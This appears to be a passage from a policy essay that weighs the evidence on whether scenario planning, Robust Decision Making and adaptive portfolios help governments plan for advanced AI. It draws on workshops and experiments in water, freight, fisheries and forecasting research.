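A portfolio needs to be robust as a whole, even if some of its options are not. It can include a power to shut down computing centres or a large bet on one line of safety research, provided that other options cover the futures where the bet fails. Choosing only options that do well in every scenario removes such bold measures, and CFG says it favours robust, tractable measures over those that suit only one future. Critics could therefore say, with some justification, that the approach produces a list of things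 nobody opposes, such as more experts and better security. They could also object to the large bill for disasters that may never come.

Sarma and colleagues fairly present the critics' objections to early regulation and to spending on preparation. Early regulation can favour big companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody will ever be able to measure how much research was lost. The argument that under-preparing is worse than over-preparing can also justify almost any spending, because its supporters can always point to a worse catastrophe.

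Paying for the ability to act later can be the best choice. Suppose an emergency testing centre would cost £200 million to build now. The government could instead spend £20 million on a site, permits and a small trained team, then £230 million to finish the centre if it were needed. Doing nothing would cost £400 million if the centre were needed, including the damage from being late. The £20 million plan has the lowest expected cost if the chance of needing the centre is between 12% and 78%. The plan is worth much less without a working signpost, because if the warning came too late half of the time, that range would shrink to between 24% and 57%.

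Planning for a single forecast isn't necessarily cheaper than planning for several futures. The Bureau of Reclamation notes that if the future turns out better than planners assumed, their decisions can be needlessly expensive or austere. CFG's zones for data centres are an example of a cheaper option. They remove obstacles, and private companies build only if there is demand, so the public cost stays small if AI progress slows.

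Resilience may also pay for itself. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that if AI accidents become common, the countries that gain most will be those that keep the most benefit after paying for the damage. For example, a country that gains £100 billion a year from AI and loses £40 billion a year to accidents has a net gain of £600 billion after ten years. One that starts two years later but loses only £20 billion a year has a net gain of £640 billion by then. These figures are invented. Jackson's four scenarios are also hypothetical, and all assume large benefits from AI. The argument is weaker if accidents turn out to be rare. Four of the sources cited here that recommend resilience or adaptive plans come from RAND, so their agreement is not strong independent evidence.

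Reversible policies further reduce the harm from mistakes. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early measures can lock in a course that is hard to correct with later rules, and recommends building revision and rollback into AI policies from the start. For example, a testing law could expire after three years unless parliament renewed it. But companies may delay spending on safety if they expect the law to lapse.

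Some options disappear while a government waits. CFG thinks Europe's hold on parts of the chip industry could weaken within years, leaving it with less to bargain with. Released model files can't be recalled, and a testing team that has left for industry may not come back. Officials who put off a decision to keep their options open should write down which options will still exist at the next review.

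## What experiments and workshops show about the methods

Repeating these exercises every few months would take up a lot of officials' time, so a government should want evidence that they lead to better decisions. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, explain that comparing organisations that use a method with those that don't rarely provides this evidence, because too many other things affect how a decision turns out. An earlier study found faster growth and higher profits at companies that used scenario planning, but strong companies may be more likely to adopt it. With the £1 billion AI budget, the government would also never see what a different budget would have done.

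Researchers have mostly studied the people who use the methods, measuring their confidence, understanding, choices and preferences. Any of these can improve without anyone making a better decision.

### Three methods in front of the same planners

RAND compared the methods directly at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, the Californian water supplier whose long-term plan it was testing. Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, describes four workshops for the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members. Over the first three, the analysts presented traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and RDM, and surveyed participants during the sessions.

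The traditional scenarios formed a two-by-two matrix. One axis ran from a slightly warmer and wetter climate to a hotter and drier one, and the other was whether the agency met the goals in its own plan. There were no shortages in the wetter climate, but in the drier one they occurred in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and 42% if it missed them. For RDM, the analysts tested the plan in 200 futures, and its costs passed $3.75 billion in 120 of them. Participants rated both sets of scenarios.

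| Statement | Traditional scenarios | RDM scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The results can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| They give information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| They are easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The planners found the RDM scenarios a little more useful and much harder to explain. They saw no difference in how well the two kinds of scenarios showed ways to improve the plan, which is surprising because RDM is designed to find a plan's weaknesses and fix them. However, Lempert reports that the RDM scenarios started a discussion of adaptive strategies, which the ratings may not have captured.

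The matrix did better than RAND's general criticisms of the technique would suggest. It included two of the three factors that scenario discovery identified, missing only the fall in the share of rain that reaches the groundwater. One of its axes was partly under the agency's control, so the matrix was bound to encourage the agency to carry out its existing plan.

RAND developed one of the methods, ran the workshops and wrote the questions. People who see several methods in a row may also judge the later ones by what they learned from the earlier ones. Lempert gives no ratings for the probabilistic forecasts, so the workshops can't settle whether to use odds. RAND's fuller account, *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008), was meant partly as a basis for refining the approach, and the workshops are probably best understood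 as a user test of RDM.

The fourth workshop covered plans that the agency could update as conditions changed. In the model, allowing updates cut the number of futures with excessive costs from 120 to 30. Afterwards, 35% of participants thought the consequences of bad climate change would be more serious than they had believed, and 40% thought a bad outcome was more likely, but 75% were also more confident that the agency's planners could cope. The agency decided to increase its near-term investment in water efficiency. Alarming forecasts can make people give up, so it is encouraging that concern and confidence rose together. But the workshop had no comparison group, and nobody could check whether the extra confidence was justified.

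### Computed scenarios in experiments

*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments and a set of interviews that tested scenario discovery. The experiments dealt with failures that fit into a box only when an algorithm merges several factors into one. Users preferred the merged versions, but mainly when the factors were similar in kind.

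In the invented AI example with speed and jump, officials would probably accept a single limit on the sum of the two, because both reduce the time officials have to react. They would be less likely to accept a limit on a weighted sum of office unemployment and the price of chips, even if it separated failures from successes perfectly.

In the interviews, experts found scenarios written by people easier to understand and most useful for scoping (working out what a problem includes). They thought computed scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for understanding trade-offs and making choices. This closely matches the Inland Empire ratings, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Lempert and his RAND colleague Sandra Berry worked on both studies. Both studies also report a serious drawback of RAND's own method, though, which makes them more believable.

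In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a great deal of uncertainty. Each participant explored many options with a computer tool that presented either forecasts or scenarios. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group significantly more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

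This supports an assumption behind both methods, that the way analysts present uncertainty can change a decision even when people have the same options. It doesn't show that the scenario group chose better. A robust strategy usually does somewhat worse in the likely futures, so someone with good reason to trust the forecast might be right to reject that strategy. The experiment also compared scenarios with forecasts, not a matrix with RDM. A government could reasonably expect a similar effect from either method if the analysis includes the worst futures.

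### What scenario planning does to experts' judgement

Phadnis and colleagues used the axes technique to write four scenarios for American freight transport, then ran three workshops at public agencies that had to choose investments for the next 30 years. The experts who took part included company owners, transport executives and government planners. They judged each investment before the workshop, after working with one scenario, and again after hearing about all four scenarios.

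The workshops left overall confidence almost unchanged. In the first, experts were "highly certain" of 158 of their 343 judgements beforehand and 157 afterwards. In the second, average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. Yet 55% of the individual judgements changed in the first workshop and 69% in the second. Some experts became more confident and others less, and the changes cancelled out.

There was no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. People who answer the same question twice often give different answers, so some of the changes would have happened without the scenarios. The direction of the changes is better evidence of the scenarios' effect. When experts in the second workshop changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% became more favourable to it. Across all the investments, the figure was 47%. But these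 experts had also voted on which investments were useful, so they may partly have been staying consistent with their own votes.

If the effect is real, reading only one scenario may bias the reader. An official who spends a day with GO-Science's Take-Off scenario may come to favour whatever would help in that scenario. The same could happen to someone who follows the AI Futures Project's advice and writes a long story about a single policy.

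The third workshop tested whether scenarios lead people to prefer flexibility. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings, 27 experts chose among four strategies.

| Strategy | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second least flexible | 15% | 15% |
| Second most flexible | 12% | 23% |
| Set aside money for that type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

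This is the most useful result for a government that wants to keep its options open, and it fits the water agency's interest in plans it could update. Its statistical support is weaker than it first appears, because the significance tests treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent when they came from only 27 people, about 13 from each. The questionnaire pointed out how flexible each strategy was, which may have prompted some of the change. Half of the answers still favoured the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the poor state of American roads and bridges may have made immediate building look necessary whatever happened.

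Earlier experiments with students found conflicting effects on confidence. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker in which business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests lower confidence. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students who used scenarios became more confident in long-range forecasts, such as the murder rate in Chicago, than a control group that saw no scenarios. The studies used different tasks and designs. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that they also failed to reproduce Schoemaker's finding. These results are too inconsistent to justify recommending scenario planning to ministers as a way to reduce overconfidence.

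The evidence on framing is more favourable. People often choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss, for example when a retraining scheme "saves 900 of 1,000 jobs" or "loses 100". *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just completed an elaborate exercise may be inclined to think it helped.

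### Inflated odds and narrow ranges

Imagining futures can also make people worse at estimating probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for the possible Canadian futures added up to 158%. Their forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for things that didn't happen. Open-minded specialists in the topic made the largest errors, while experts with one big theory dismissed the odder possibilities and did better.

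The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret with only two topics, since an event that didn't happen may still have had a good chance. The total of 158% is an error regardless of what happened to Canada. That error should worry people who plan for AI, because open-minded specialists are the people they would most want to involve.

Tetlock's result probably differs from the steady confidence in the freight workshops because the studies measured different things. Tetlock asked how likely various events were, while Phadnis and colleagues asked how sure people were that an agency should build something. An expert could easily come to think a trade war is more likely without becoming more certain about whether to build a railway.

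RDM asks for probabilities last, but they can still be inflated because participants have by then spent hours discussing one scenario. At the Inland Empire agency, the estimate for the dry scenario was about 30%, just above the 25% needed to justify extra efficiency measures. If that estimate had been inflated as much as the totals in Tetlock's study, the figure without inflation would have been 19%, and the recommendation would have changed. The actual error was probably smaller, since the estimate also drew on climate models. Analysts can reduce the risk by asking for the probability of the scenario and of all other outcomes combined, and making the two add up to 100%. A vivid story can still bias the answers, so it also helps to ask some people who weren't at the workshop.

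When planners set the extremes, they have the opposite problem of imagining too little. The standard matrix procedure asks for outcomes that are extreme but plausible. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that wording on 264 British and other English-speaking volunteers with university degrees, recruited online. Each participant saw diagrams of the forces that affect house prices and deaths from COVID-19, along with a current figure, then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones.

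For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". For COVID-19 deaths, the ranges for "plausible" and "probable" were not reliably different, and "surprising" again gave the widest, though a few enormous answers raised its average. The participants weren't experts on either subject, and they did only one step of the procedure, working alone and online. A wider range also isn't always better, since wild guesses can widen it.

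Still, the change takes no extra work. RDM analysts could use the same wording when they ask experts for the lowest and highest value of each factor, though the experiment didn't test that. They should ask separately how likely a surprising value is, and should not rely only on the person who was just asked to name it.

### A game with a winning strategy

None of these studies tested whether people's decisions turned out better, though advocates sometimes write as though the question were settled. A slide in Lempert (2021), *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, states that RDM "helps people make better decisions, not better predictions". The presentation supports this with computer analyses, including a stress test of the Sacramento region's transport plan and a simulated town whose residents disagree about polluting a lake. Such examples can show that a plan does better within a model,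 but not that officials who use RDM choose better plans than officials who don't.

In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) came closer to measuring outcomes. Participants played a business simulation over several rounds, in which a strategy that had worked stopped working and players had to change it to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped players less if they had been very successful with the old strategy.

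A game with a right answer can test whether scenario exercises improve decisions, but this one rewarded change. If the exercises only make people more willing to change, participants would do well in this game and badly in one where the old strategy was still the best. A government planning for advanced AI could change too little, by continuing to fund a retraining scheme that no longer makes sense, or too much, by abandoning steady safety research after an exciting workshop.

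In the freight workshops, experts were also less likely to change the judgements they held most confidently. About 36% of these changed after the experts worked with one scenario, compared with roughly 70% of the rest in the first workshop. Part of that difference comes from the scale, because someone already at the top can't become more confident. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one, and suggests that interviews before a workshop can help show whether an organisation is ready to listen. Confident experts and successful organisations seem to be the hardest to influence. In AI policy, these would include the leading companies, whose approach has been very successful commercially.

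Scenario planning may change how people decide as well as what they decide. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, studied participants in four companies and found that they tended to shift towards more intuitive styles. That could help an experienced manager in a familiar industry. The benefit is more doubtful for a minister deciding about advanced AI, because nobody has the experience that good intuition depends on.

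### From water and freight to AI

Some of these results probably apply to AI because they concern how people think and act, not the details of water or road planning. Ministers will find a scenario defined by numerical limits hard to explain on any subject, and AI experts can overestimate probabilities as easily as experts on Canada can. The shift towards flexible options may also apply, although some flexible options in AI disappear while officials wait.

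The usefulness of RDM is the result least likely to transfer to planning for advanced AI. The Inland Empire planners strongly agreed that they could use the results, but they were partly judging a water model that followed their agency's own plan and assumptions. They could also check the model against their own knowledge of the area's rainfall, reservoirs and customers. An official who sees a computed scenario about three AI labs has no such check, and may trust it too much or ignore it.

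Even the effects of stories vary a great deal with the subject. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which people and an AI system wrote stories together about the participant's own life under different policies. One experiment covered science funding, with 1,007 participants, and the other covered cyberattacks on satellites, with 894. Compared with reading an expert's description, the personal stories shifted attitudes on satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 71st percentile of the comparison group. The shift on science funding was only 0.16. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the satellite effect was 0.67 and the science funding effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the same technique's effect varied this much between two policy topics, a result from a fishery is at best a rough guide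 to what would happen with an AI budget.

The experiments also raise a concern about scenarios that AI helps to write. The AI system supplied most of the concrete detail that made the stories feel real, and the technique made people feel closer to the future they described even when they disliked AI. A department could use the technique to get officials to take a neglected danger seriously, or to win support for a policy it had already chosen.

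Experiments on AI experts have a similar limit. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. One was a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. A survey like this can show which arguments change experts' minds, but not whether a scenario helps anyone divide a budget, because none of the readings required the experts to compare policies.

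The biggest difference between these fields is feedback. A water agency sees every year how much rain fell and whether customers went short, so its managers can gradually learn which forecasts and plans to trust. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, borrowed the phrase "outcome-irrelevant learning structure" to describe political experts who explained away their mistakes about the Soviet Union and never had to correct them. Much of AI policy has the same problem. If no catastrophe happens by 2035, supporters of safety spending will say that it worked and critics will say that it was never needed.

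However, AI also produces many smaller surprises quickly. A government could randomly assign teams of officials to a two-by-two matrix, to RDM with a simple model, or to an ordinary discussion, with equal time to write a plan for the next year. At the end of that year, judges who didn't know each team's method would score how well its plan dealt with events such as the sudden withdrawal of a leading model or a break-in by AI agents. Including a few teams whose best plan was to change nothing would show whether the methods only make people more willing to change.

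The main obstacle to comparing the methods by experiment is the number of teams needed. If half of the teams using one method would have a workable plan for a typical surprise, compared with 70% of those using another, an experiment would need about 93 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard. With five people in each team, that comes to 930 officials for two methods and about 1,400 for three. Teams from several countries could share the work. Derbyshire and colleagues (2023) recommend repeating such experiments in varied settings, because an effect that appears in most of them is more likely to be real. Even a large trial would only test how the methods handle events that happen within a year or so, and would provide very little evidence about how they handle a disaster that has never happened.
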